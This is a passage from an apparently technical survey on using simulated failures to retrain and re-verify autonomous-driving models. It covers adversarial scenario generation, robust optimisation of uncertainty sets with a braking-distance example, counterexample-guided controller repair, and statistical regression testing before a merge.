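Pᵢ is the probability of the opponent's path i, and Pⱼ is the probability of the model's drive j. The term cᵢⱼ is zero if the two don't collide and close to 1 if they do, with slightly more weight on early collisions. Suppose the model has five equally likely drives. A violent swerve by the opponent has a probability of 0.02 and hits all five, while a cut-in has a probability of 0.2 and hits two. Ignoring timing, the swerve scores 0.02 and the cut-in 0.08, so the opponent cuts in. The program then runs the scene with that path, and the model learns from the result.

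Generating an attack took about 3 seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for an earlier method, which made it practical to generate new ones throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes and tested on 100 others:

| Traffic during training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
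| Recorded | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks written as rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks fixed before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

The same program generated the attacks for training and for testing, so the results with recorded traffic are better evidence. In recorded traffic, training on updated attacks cut crashes by about a third while barely reducing the distance driven. Training on rule-based attacks also prevented crashes, but it made the model drive so cautiously that it completed 10 percentage points less of the route.

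#### The objection to training for the worst case

In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Lamarck's Driving School* that the most dangerous scenarios are not necessarily the most useful for training. Methods like CAT select scenarios for their danger, which may bias training towards the worst case, whereas a team wants scenarios that improve the model's driving.

They therefore used an evolutionary search to choose the mixture of training scenarios. In each of 12 generations, they trained ten models on different mixtures, kept the models that drove best afterwards, and recombined the mixtures. The next generation started from the surviving models and kept what they had learned, hence the reference to Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit what their parents acquire. The researchers then averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed six-stage schedule. It begins with dense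 traffic, moves on to smooth driving, fast interactions, road layout and safety margins, and ends with calm traffic, so the danger does not rise steadily.

Ye and colleagues compared the new schedule with CAT and two other methods, training five models with each. All the models used the same 400 source scenes and the same number of training steps. On a scale from 0 to 100, training on recorded traffic scored 78.6, an easy-to-hard curriculum 79.8, CAT 80.1 and the new schedule 82.7.

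This supports a weaker claim than the objection. CAT did no measurable harm. Its models scored slightly higher than those trained on recorded traffic, though with five models each, the difference could be chance. On scenes from a second dataset, CAT's models collided less often than the new schedule's (20.0% against 21.9%) but left the road twice as often, which fits the idea that training against collisions neglects other skills.

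The comparison also gave the new schedule an advantage. Finding it took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as each method in the comparison was allowed, and the search used other scenes from the two test datasets. Because the pool of scenarios included 658 that CAT had generated, the study is better evidence for limiting the share and timing of adversarial scenarios than for leaving them out.

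### Whether the loop can be repeated

A retrained model will have new failures, so a team would naturally run the loop again. *World Engine* reports results for only one round. When Li and colleagues ran several rounds on their 58.3-million-parameter model, it tended to become unstable. They suspect that so small a model can't learn new corrections without disturbing what it has already learned, and they leave open whether a larger one could.

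Luo and colleagues' models improved over five rounds, and *TakeAD* (2025), which trains a model to prefer an expert's actions after the expert has taken over, reports improvement up to the fourth round. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case because its planner is also small and it reports what happens without its safeguards.

Their planner chooses among 4,096 possible paths. After each simulated drive, the program goes back to the seconds before a failure and scores the available paths with a rule-based formula. If none is acceptable, the program discards that moment as unrecoverable. Otherwise, the best-scoring paths become the correct answers for supervised training. The method thus combines practice in the simulator with learning by copying. *CounterPlay* (2026) similarly backs up from a failure, retries with a different driving style and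 trains on the recoveries that work. *RefineDrive* (2026) first trains on corrected failures and only then applies reinforcement learning.

Gong and colleagues also keep a memory of up to 4,096 earlier corrections. In every round the planner trains on these again and learns to reproduce the scores it once gave to the alternatives. On a set of hard nuPlan scenarios, the results were:

| Version | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
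|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving as the correct answer, no memory | 60.7 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| Best available path as the correct answer, no memory | 60.7 | 71.3 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Full method, with memory | 60.7 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Both versions without the memory eventually got worse, although the planner was the same size throughout, so size alone doesn't determine whether repeated rounds are stable. The scores are probably too high, because the researchers tested on the same scenarios they had collected the corrections from. But copying the human recordings of those scenarios raised the score by only 0.1, so the planner had not simply memorised them.

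Several differences might explain why World Engine's model became unstable:

- **What the safeguards protect.** The KL penalty and the ordinary driving data preserve what the base model knew, not what it learned in an earlier round. If π_ref is still the original model in round two, the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that round one corrected. If the team replaces π_ref after every round, the penalty limits each step but not the total drift.
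- **The training signal.** Luo and colleagues and Gong and colleagues used correct answers, which vary less than rewards from trial and error. But reinforcement learning doesn't rule out repetition. A different paper with the same main title, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), alternates supervised training and reinforcement learning over several rounds. The supervised model from each round serves as the reference for the penalty, and the reward depends partly on how closely the car follows an expert's path.
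- **Size and task.** Luo and colleagues' two vision-language-action models contain language models with two to three billion parameters, and in one of them training changed only the part that plans the path. Gong and colleagues' planner is small, but it receives the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. World Engine's model has to work these out from camera images with the same 58.3 million parameters.
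- **Rejecting bad rounds.** When Luo and colleagues accepted every round's version, the fourth round made the model worse. Some of their steady improvement over five rounds therefore comes from discarding the rounds that failed.

The memory is the best supported of these explanations because of Gong and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has yet reported adding one to World Engine. The experiment is also a reason to run more than one round. After the first, their planner had far fewer collisions, but its progress score had dropped from 94.8 to 74.7. The next four rounds raised the score to 91.8 and kept the gain in safety.

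## Using failures to redesign the uncertainty set

Retraining changes how a model behaves, but not which conditions the system has to handle. Engineers choose those conditions when they define the uncertainty set, and a failure may show that they chose them badly.

Braking gives a simple example. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs enough clear road to stop before a stationary obstacle. It covers 20t metres during a reaction time of t seconds. If it then brakes at a m/s², it needs another 20²/(2a) metres, so the total is:

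gap = 20t + 200/a

Suppose the engineers assume a reaction time of at most 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration of at least 6 m/s². In the worst case the car needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres, so they design it to keep that much clear road ahead.

### The robust problem

Robust optimisation puts the same reasoning in a general form:

min over θ of max over u in U of ℓ(θ, u)

The design θ may be a single number, such as the gap, or all the weights of a neural network. U is the uncertainty set, u is one condition in it, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the design does in that condition. In the braking example, u is a pair (t, a), and the engineers want the smallest gap that prevents a crash for every pair in U. The adversarial training in *CAT* has the same structure, with the behaviour of the other traffic as u.

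This approach ignores how likely each condition is. According to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treating all conditions in the set equally and looking only at the worst one can make robust designs too conservative for practical use. The distributional version therefore uses a set of probability distributions:

min over θ of max over P in B(P̂, r) of E_P[ℓ(θ, u)]

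P̂ is the distribution of the recorded conditions, and B(P̂, r) is a ball containing every distribution within distance r of it. E_P is the average loss when conditions follow the distribution P. When r is zero, the ball contains only P̂, and the problem becomes ordinary training on the average loss over the recorded conditions. A larger r gives a more cautious design.

When a test fails, engineers first need to know whether the condition was inside U. Suppose the car crashes with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s². It needed a gap of only 34.6 metres, so the 43.3-metre design should have prevented the crash. Perhaps the car didn't keep its gap, or the formula leaves out the time the brakes take to reach full force. If the design is a neural network, it may not have been trained well enough. Enlarging U might hide such a fault by adding a margin, but wouldn't repair it.

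A failure outside U means the engineers either drew the set too small or excluded the condition on purpose. On ice, for example, a car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 210 metres to stop. The engineers could reasonably leave ice out of U and require the car to drive slowly on it instead.

A single failure can't lie inside or outside a ball of distributions, so the engineers have to compare failure rates. If the design should fail in at most 1% of drives under every distribution in the ball, but fails in 5% of a large random sample of real drives, either the ball is too small or the optimisation didn't keep the failure rate within 1% across the ball.

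### Solving the problem one failure at a time

U usually contains infinitely many conditions, so a program can't check a design against all of them. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, describe a procedure that works with a short list:

1. Find the best design for the conditions on the list, which at first contains only the expected one.
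2. Search U for the condition in which this design violates the requirement most.
3. Stop if the violation is within a small tolerance. Otherwise, add the condition to the list and return to step 1.

If the expected condition is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the first design has a gap of 31 metres. The search finds that a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² requires 43.3 metres, and adds that condition to the list. The second design uses the 43.3-metre gap, the search finds no violation, and the procedure stops. Designs with many variables take more rounds, because a change that fixes one condition may cause a violation in another.

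Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the procedure ends. Whenever it adds a condition, the current design violates the requirement there by more than the tolerance V, and every later design has to satisfy it. If a requirement can change by at most G for each unit of change in the design, each later design must be more than V/G away from the current one. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a bounded region, so if all possible designs lie within a ball of radius R and have n variables, the number of rounds is at most:

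(RG/V + 1)ⁿ

If RG/V is 10, the limit is 121 rounds for two variables and about 10⁵² for fifty. Mutapcic and Boyd report that in practice the procedure typically takes about ten rounds to reach a good approximate solution.

The proof requires the search to find the worst violation every time. An approximate search underestimates the violation, so the procedure may stop too early. The proof also covers nonconvex problems, but step 1 may be too hard to solve for them.

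Both steps are harder with neural networks. Training finds weights that work reasonably well, but they may not be the best and may not satisfy every condition on the list. The search is also unreliable. *L2O-CCG* (Zhou, Drgoňa and Dvorkin, 2026) lists the methods available for different kinds of cost function and set. For simple functions, the search can be exact. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it can be exact when the set has flat sides, but it takes a lot of computation. For neural networks in general, only heuristics are available, whatever the shape of the set.

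Zhou and colleagues trained a program to do the search, and it was 10 to 100 times faster than classical methods on a problem in managing a building's heating and cooling. The program calculates the true cost of each condition it finds before deciding whether to stop. This catches errors in its estimate of that condition's cost, but it can't reveal a worse condition the search missed.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) asked when repairing a model one counterexample at a time is certain to end. They proved that it ends for linear models and single neurons if the requirement is also linear, the inputs are bounded and the search finds the worst violation. In these cases the worst violation is always at a corner of the input set, and the number of corners is finite. For networks with unbounded inputs, the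 repair may never end. They could not determine whether it always ends in the most common case, a network with bounded inputs.

They also showed that the repair may never end if the search can return any counterexample, even for a very simple model. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, which should be as close to zero as possible but at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, so the right answer is 1. If the search returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, each value is a counterexample and θ rises to match it. But these values approach 1/2 without ever reaching it, so the repair never ends. A search for the worst violation would have returned x = 1 immediately.

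This problem did not appear in their experiments. Repairing an image classifier and a set of aircraft-control networks was usually faster when the search stopped at the first counterexample, because finding the worst one took much longer. However, they used a verifier, which can prove that no counterexample remains. A team testing a camera-based driving model in a full simulator usually has only a falsifier, so when the search stops finding failures, the team can't tell whether the repair is finished.

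### Ways to enlarge the set

Suppose tests of the 43.3-metre design find two failures outside the original set. In one, the car takes 0.8 seconds to react and brakes at 6.5 m/s². In the other, it takes 0.4 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s².

| Condition | Reaction time (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the original box | 0.5 | 6 | 43.3 |
| Failure with a slow reaction | 0.8 | 6.5 | 46.8 |
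| Failure with weak braking | 0.4 | 4 | 58.0 |
| Worst case in the enlarged box | 0.8 | 4 | 66.0 |

#### A wider box or a convex hull

The simplest change is to widen the limits until they include both failures. The new box allows reaction times up to 0.8 seconds and braking as weak as 4 m/s². A slower reaction or weaker braking always increases the gap the car needs, so the worst case is the corner where both are at their limits. There the car needs 66 metres.

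The convex hull is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains the original box and both failures. The gap is a convex function, so it reaches its largest value over the hull at a corner. Each corner is either a corner of the original box or one of the two failures, and the largest gap among them is 58 metres.

The box adds 8 metres to the hull's 58 because it combines the slow reaction from one failure with the weak braking from the other, a combination that no test produced. The reaction is 0.4 seconds longer than in the failure that determines the hull's distance, and the car travels the extra 8 metres in that time.

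The better choice depends on how often the two problems occur together. If heavy rain both delays the detection of obstacles and makes the road slippery, the combination may be common. A car with a 58-metre gap would then hit the obstacle at 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. But if the slow reaction comes from an overloaded computer and the weak braking from worn tyres, the two may be independent. If they are, and each occurs in one drive in 1,000, both occur in only one drive in a million. The engineers need to find out how often the combination occurs from driving records or from the causes of the failures. Another simulation of the corner wouldn't help, because the formula already predicts a crash there.

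#### A larger ball of distributions

Early distributional methods often defined their uncertainty sets only by quantities such as the mean and variance. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, very different distributions can share these values, so the sets included implausible ones. Researchers therefore turned to balls of adjustable size around the recorded data.

One common measure of size is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of probability moved by how far it moves. Suppose the longest recorded reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the engineers want to allow for 0.8 seconds in 1% of drives. Counting only reaction time, they have to move 1% of the probability by 0.3 seconds, which requires a radius of 0.003. The same radius lets 3% of drives become 0.1 seconds slower, or 0.1% become 3 seconds slower. A larger ball therefore allows many changes besides the one the tests found, and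 the engineers may have to limit the reaction time to exclude unrealistic values.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *World Engine* uses to limit changes to a driving model, would not work here because it becomes infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to a condition missing from the records. A ball based on it can only change how common the recorded conditions are, not add a new kind of failure.

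#### A set learned by a generative model

*A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues, 2025) presents AGRO, a method that learns the shape of the uncertainty set from data. AGRO trains two neural networks together. One compresses each recorded condition into a few numbers, and the other reconstructs a condition from those numbers. The uncertainty set contains every condition the second network produces from points within a chosen radius of zero. If slow reactions and weak braking rarely occur together in the records, this set can leave out that combination, which a box would include.

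AGRO searches this set by repeatedly changing the compressed numbers in the direction that raises the cost. It starts from several random points but may still miss the worst condition. Compared with a standard robust method, it reduced costs by up to 1.8% in a production and distribution problem and by up to 8% in planning the expansion of a power system. Both problems involve many uncertain quantities, so simple uncertainty sets such as boxes include many unrealistic combinations.

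AGRO learns from ordinary records, so adding two failures to thousands of those records would probably change the uncertainty set very little. To include the failures in the set, a team would have to give them extra weight during training or add them separately.

#### A set shaped by the decisions it leads to

The 43.3-metre gap also protects the car in some conditions outside the original box. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², for example, the car needs only 41 metres. A set can therefore lead to a safe design without containing most of the conditions the car will meet.

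The usual practice is to build a set that contains, say, 95% of likely conditions and then optimise the design for that set. In *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, Wang, Becker and colleagues (2024) argue that separating these steps often leads to very conservative decisions, because the set has to work for every possible problem. Their method instead adjusts the set's size and shape to make the resulting decisions as good as possible on average, while limiting the average constraint violation in the worst few percent of cases.

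In tests on investment portfolios and inventory management, the method did better than traditional ones on new data. Its guarantee applies to a family of related problems as a whole, not to each one. An uncertainty set for driving could therefore meet its target for all roads taken together and still be inadequate for one type of junction.

### Using held-out data to choose the size

A team can't use failures found by a search to decide how large the uncertainty set should be, because the search is designed to find unusual conditions. To choose the size, the team needs a random sample of the conditions in which the system will operate.

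The scenario approach draws such a sample and requires the design to handle every condition in it. In the braking example, the engineers would record the gap needed in each of N random drives and choose the largest. If more than 1% of all drives needed an even larger gap, the probability that none of these appeared in the sample would be less than 0.99ᴺ. With 299 drives, this bound is just under 5%. The engineers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the gap is enough in at least 99% of drives. To say the same about 99.999% of drives, they would need about 300,000 drives.

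Brenner and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide how many held-out records they need to set AGRO's radius. They compress these records, measure how far each lies from zero and choose a radius that includes the required share. This guarantees only that the compressed records fall within the radius, because the second network reproduces the original conditions imperfectly.

The scenario approach becomes impractical for larger designs because the required sample grows in proportion to the number of design variables (Starreveld, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *ROBIST*). A neural network has millions of these variables, and the theory also assumes a convex problem.

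ROBIST, their own method, needs fewer conditions for the design because it tests the result separately. It divides the data into three parts and uses the first to optimise the design repeatedly for a short list of conditions. If the design fails too often, ROBIST adds one of the conditions the design violated. If the design seems too cautious, ROBIST removes a condition at random. Occasionally it does the opposite to avoid getting stuck. It then uses the second part of the data to choose among the designs and the third to measure how reliable the chosen one is.

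The researchers illustrate this with a small problem. The program has to make x₁ + x₂ as large as possible, with neither number above 1, while keeping z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ at or below 1 with a probability of at least 90%. The values z₁ and z₂ vary randomly between −1 and 1, and each part of the data contains 100 examples. The reliability that ROBIST certifies is:

γ = p − √(p(1 − p) · c/N)

Here p is the share of the N examples in which the design works, and c is 6.63 for the chosen confidence level of 99%. The first design, (1, 1), has a value of 2 and works in 87 of the 100 examples, so γ is only 0.78. The program adds a violated example and gets (0.4, 1), which has a value of 1.4 and works in 97. This raises γ to 0.93, which is more than necessary, so the program removes an example and continues. After 100 rounds, the chosen design has a value of 1.37 and a certified reliability of 0.93 on the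 third part of the data.

Starreveld and colleagues say that the formula is an approximation for large samples, and it is inaccurate when failures are rare. If a design works in all 100 examples, p is 1 and the formula gives a certified reliability of 100%. But a design that fails in 4% of cases would pass all 100 random tests about 1.7% of the time. A team working on a safety-critical system should therefore replace the formula with an exact calculation like the one for the 299 drives.

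ROBIST can remove conditions from the set, which would also be useful in a retraining loop. If a team adds every failure and never removes any, the design can only become more cautious.

### What a larger set costs

On a road where the car can see only 43.3 metres ahead, it can't increase its gap and has to slow down instead. It could drive at 20 m/s with the original set, but only at 17.1 m/s with the convex hull and 15.7 m/s with the enlarged box. These lower speeds would apply on every such road, even on dry days when the car's brakes work perfectly.

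Mutapcic and Boyd's antenna example shows how much a robust design can worsen performance when there are no errors. They designed an array of 40 antennas to receive signals from one direction and reject those from others. With the antennas exactly in place, the ordinary design let through unwanted signals at a level of at most 0.0026, but small position errors ruined its performance. The robust design kept the level at or below 0.212 for any position error up to 3% of a wavelength, but its level with the antennas exactly in place was 0.205, about 79 times that of the ordinary design.

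Expert knowledge can reduce this cost. For example, *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) shows how to discard values that would imply that an experienced manager's past decisions were much worse than anyone believes.

#### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A single false failure can determine a whole worst-case design if it is extreme, whereas one wrong image among thousands usually has little effect on a trained network. Suppose the weak braking came from a simulator that made wet roads too slippery. Without that failure, the enlarged box would require 49.3 metres instead of 66, and the convex hull 46.8 instead of 58.

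Engineers should therefore confirm a failure even more carefully before adding it to the uncertainty set than before training on it. A second simulator may use the same simplified tyre model as the first, so measurements on a real road are better evidence for quantities such as braking.

#### Failures that are too improbable

A real failure may still be too rare to justify changing the design, so a team that adds every failure that falsification finds to the uncertainty set may design for events that will almost never happen. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025) say in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* that a well-chosen set generally should not contain every possible outcome, because including them all would make the design too conservative.

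To decide, the engineers need to estimate how likely the failure is and how much harm it would cause. With the original 43.3-metre gap, the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s in the slow-reaction failure and at 10.8 m/s in the weak-braking failure. If the two were equally rare, the weak-braking failure would deserve more attention. But a larger gap might create other risks, for example if other drivers cut into it more often. Engineers who exclude a failure should record why, so they can reconsider if the failure turns out to be more common than they thought.

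### Adaptive policies just outside the set

The car could avoid some of this loss by adjusting its gap to the weather, for example by keeping 43.3 metres on dry roads and 58 metres in rain. In robust optimisation, this is an adaptive policy, which makes some decisions only after observing the conditions. Within the uncertainty set, the best adaptive policy is at least as good as the best fixed one.

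Zhu and Bertsimas show that such policies can fail badly just outside the set. In their example, a planner expects 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods and divides the power between two uses. The supply in a period may differ from the forecast by up to 1 unit, and the differences in the two periods can add up to at most 1. The planner must cover any shortage with expensive power from the grid.

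The best fixed plan uses 1 unit per period, for a total of 2, because either period might have only 1 unit available. In each period, the adaptive plan gives 1 unit to one use and 1 + u units to the other, where u is that period's difference from the forecast. It delivers at least 3 units in total, because the two periods can't both be 1 unit short.

But suppose the supply falls 1.5 units below the forecast, which is outside the set. The fixed plan still works if the planner buys half a unit from the grid. The adaptive plan would give the second use 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 units, which is impossible. Making the plan adaptive created this new way to fail, because under the fixed plan the requirement that no use receive a negative amount did not depend on the supply.

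Zhu and Bertsimas compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. They suggest using larger sets for requirements that the system must never violate and smaller ones for those with a backup. If the planner requires non-negative amounts even when the supply falls 2 units short, an optimal plan gives each use 1 + u/2 units. This plan still delivers at least 3 units within the original set and remains possible even if the supply falls to zero. The larger set doesn't lower the guaranteed minimum in this example, but stricter requirements generally leave a plan less freedom to adapt.

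The car has a similar weakness. A car that shortens its gap on dry roads, instead of always keeping 58 metres, depends on its rain sensor. If the sensor misses the rain, the car may hit an obstacle at 10.8 m/s. The engineers may have treated the sensor as perfect when they defined the uncertainty set, because the fixed design never used it. A neural network that drives a car is also an adaptive policy, since it responds to every new image. Zhu and Bertsimas recommend testing on distributions that extend beyond that set, which would help reveal such failures.

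### A controller redesigned from its own failures

AGRO, ROBIST and the method from Wang and colleagues all build their sets or designs from sampled data. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) instead used test failures to revise an uncertainty set, then redesigned a controller around it without changing the perception software.

The uncertainty set describes the errors the perception software might make. For each true position of the car, it gives a range of estimates the controller might receive. The researchers first assumed there were no errors, designed a controller on that basis and used VerifAI to search for failures in simulation. They then grouped the data from the failed runs into clusters. For each cluster, a program calculated upper and lower limits that contained all the recorded estimates. The researchers designed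 a new controller to work for any estimate within these limits and repeated the search.

They first applied this to keeping a car in its lane. The controller steered using the car's heading, which it knew accurately, and its distance from the lane centre, which it estimated from a camera image. The failures showed that these estimates became unreliable when the car was far from the centre or pointing in the wrong direction. The redesigned controller raised the weight on the heading from 0.5 to 3.93 and lowered the weight on the estimated distance from 0.8 to 0.63. The researchers needed only 11 failed runs, after which the search found no more failures. Uniform random testing had not produced any of these failures.

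In the other task, a car had to stop before some traffic cones without being hit from behind. The controller slowed the car to a moderate speed when it detected the cones and began its final braking only when the estimated distance fell below a threshold, set at 25 metres in the first design. This design failed when the network put the cones less than 25 metres away although they were much farther. The car then braked too early and the car behind hit it.

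After the first revision, the search found only a few failures, all with a broken-down vehicle of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final design ignored distance estimates above 16.5 metres and slowed to 7.6 m/s instead of 7.02 m/s on detecting the cones. By then the researchers had used 40 failures, and the search found no more. Dreossi and colleagues found a similar problem with colours, but here the remedy was to rely on the network only at short range, without adding training images.

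Ghosh and colleagues say that, in their experience, this approach improves safety with far less data than improving the perception software does, but they do not report a direct comparison. They also relied on experts to choose the form of the controller and the quantities to include in the uncertainty set. If the perception errors had depended on a quantity the experts left out, such as the time of day, the set could not have represented this directly.

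The method also assumes that the perception software makes no errors wherever the search has not found a failure. This keeps the controller from becoming too cautious, but it makes the design depend heavily on the quality of the search. Both tasks were simulated, and the researchers evaluated the final controllers with the same kind of search that had found the failures used in the redesign. They acknowledge that finding no more failures does not prove the controller is safe.

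## Testing the retrained model before it is merged

A team that retrains a model has the same problem as Ghosh and colleagues, because it has already used many of its scenarios to change the system. Before merging, it needs to answer four questions, and each requires different scenarios:

| Question | Scenarios | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the failure gone? | The original failure scenario | Many new runs with the old and new models |
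| Are its variants gone? | Variants that the old model fails and that played no part in training | The same comparison on each variant |
| Did anything else get worse? | Scenarios that the old model passes | Cases that the new model fails |
| Is the overall failure rate lower? | A random sample of operating conditions, kept out of development | Estimated failure rates of both models |

The scenarios used for retraining can't show how often the new model would fail in ordinary operation. The team picked them because the old model failed in them, so they aren't a representative sample. The new model was also trained on them, so it may pass them all and be no better elsewhere. For example, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained five simulated humanoids to stand without falling, then replayed the starting positions from which each had fallen during training.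 One of the five no longer fell from any of those positions but still fell from others.

### Is the failure gone?

A team can record a scenario after a single failure even if it fails only 30% of the time, and the unchanged model will then pass about 70% of retests. If the team records 100 such scenarios, retrains the model and reruns each scenario once, it would see about 70 apparent repairs even if the training had done nothing. Searches make this worse because they try many scenarios and keep the ones that fail. If a search runs 10,000 scenarios that each fail 1% of the time, it records about 100 failures, and about 99 of them pass when rerun with the unchanged model.

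The team can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old model too. The comparison should leave out the run that first revealed the failure, since that run is in the records only because it failed. Thirteen passes in a row rule out an unchanged 30% failure rate with 99% confidence, but a partial repair is harder to detect. The team needs about 62 runs with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per run, both sets take about ten hours on one machine.

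### Are its variants gone?

A model can pass the original scenario because it has learned that particular scene, so the team also needs variants with, for example, different weather or another starting position for the other car. But such a change can remove the cause of the failure. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often variants preserve that cause, starting with 30 failures of the driving system Autoware in the CARLA simulator. For each failure, a language model described the mechanism, such as a vehicle partly blocking the route and the car not slowing down, and proposed changes that should preserve it. A program turned the proposals into scenarios the simulator could run, and two doctoral students helped to review the results.

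Of 180 variants, 94 produced some violation, but only 65 clearly reproduced the original mechanism. Another 34 were partial or borderline cases, and 81 did not reproduce it. As a control, the researchers gave the language models only a summary of the scenario and the type of violation, and 53 of 180 variants reproduced the mechanism. The difference between 65 and 53 could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Complicated failures were the hardest to vary, with a success rate of 63% for failures with one type of violation and 6% for those with three.

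Cao and colleagues ran all these variants on the unmodified driving system. If a team had run them only on a retrained model, up to 86 variants could have looked like successful repairs even though the old model violated no requirement in them either. A variant is therefore useful only if the old model fails it for the same reason it failed the original. The team also has to set some variants aside before training, because a model may memorise those it trains on.

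### Did anything else get worse?

Retraining can break cases that the old model handled, as it did when extra images of the runway intersection made TaxiNet worse. Researchers who study classifiers call such cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as:

NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{old model right on xᵢ, new model wrong on xᵢ}

N is the number of test examples, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Positive flips are the reverse, cases that the old model gets wrong and the new one gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a gain in accuracy can hide many negative flips.

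Flaky simulation scenarios produce false flips. If a scenario fails 30% of the time with both models and the team runs it once with each, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the old model passes and the new one fails. With 100 such scenarios, the team would count about 21 negative flips even if the models were identical. The team can measure this background rate by running the old model twice and counting the negative flips between the two sets of runs.

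A large suite also produces false alarms. If a good model has a 1% chance of failing each of 200 regression tests, it will fail at least one of them 87% of the time. The team should therefore rerun a failed test several times before rejecting the model.

A model can also get worse in cases that it still handles. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a classifier still recognises an image but no longer withstands small malicious changes to it. Similarly, a new model may pass a simulated scenario with a much lower robustness value than the old model did. For example, an aircraft that used to exceed the required separation by 400 feet may now exceed it by only 10. A pass-or-fail comparison would miss this, so the team should compare robustness values too.

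#### Reducing negative flips

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers a team that collects more data and then trains the original pretrained model again on the old and new data together. This obvious approach leads to a high negative flip rate. The proposed remedy is to mix the weights of the old and new models:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

An α of 0 gives the old model and an α of 1 gives the new one. The team can try values in between, looking for one that keeps the repair and causes fewer flips.

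*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that learn new categories, which is when negative flips are most likely. Its training method is meant to preserve the margins of the old categories, which measure how clearly the model separates them from the others. In extreme cases, even examples that the old model classified with high confidence flip, so a team can't limit its regression tests to scenarios that the old model barely passed.

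#### Searching for differences

A fixed test suite reveals regressions only in the scenarios it contains. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a search for scenarios in which an updated system does better or worse than the original. The method compares pairs of runs and checks a relation between them, for example that a car approaching a pedestrian slows down when visibility drops, so nobody has to specify the right speed for every scene. The search looks for scenes and changes in visibility for which one version violates this relation much more than the other.

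### How many runs a failure rate requires

To find out whether the overall failure rate has fallen, the team runs the models on random samples of operating conditions. Hoeffding's inequality applies here too. To estimate a rate to within e in either direction, with a probability d of being wrong, the number of runs is:

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

To get an estimate within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, the team needs ln(2,000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 runs. At five minutes per run, this would take 100 machines about 32 hours.

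Even an error of 0.01, or one failure in 100 runs, is too coarse for a safety-critical system, because the estimate could not distinguish a model that fails once in 200 runs from one that fails once in 10,000.

The team needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The same calculation gave 299 drives for a rate of 1 in 100.

However, this test rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 20,000 runs is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Comparing two good models also takes many runs. If the old model fails once in 1,000 runs and the new one once in 2,000, the team needs about 47,000 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

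### How a test set wears out

These numbers assume that the team has not used the test scenarios to guide its changes. Renggli and colleagues built ease.ml/ci to track such use. If a team requires an accuracy gain of at least two percentage points, with a tolerance of one point, the system calculates a range for the gain. If the measured gain is 2.5 points, the range runs from 1.5 to 3.5 and includes the two-point threshold, so the result is uncertain. The team decides in advance whether uncertain results pass or fail. For a safety requirement, they should fail.

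The test set wears out because each result can influence the next model. After H pass or fail results, there are 2ᴴ possible histories, and each might lead the developer to a different model. The guarantee has to cover all of them, so the required number of examples becomes:

N = (H · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With 32 models, a tolerance of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability, the test needs about 157,000 examples. If the developer never sees the results, the guarantee has to cover only 32 models, and 63,000 examples are enough.

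Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise that needs only 63,000 test examples. The developer sees every result, but the team replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, every result has been a failure, so the developer learns little about the test set. This suits a merge gate that few models pass, because each pass requires a new test set.

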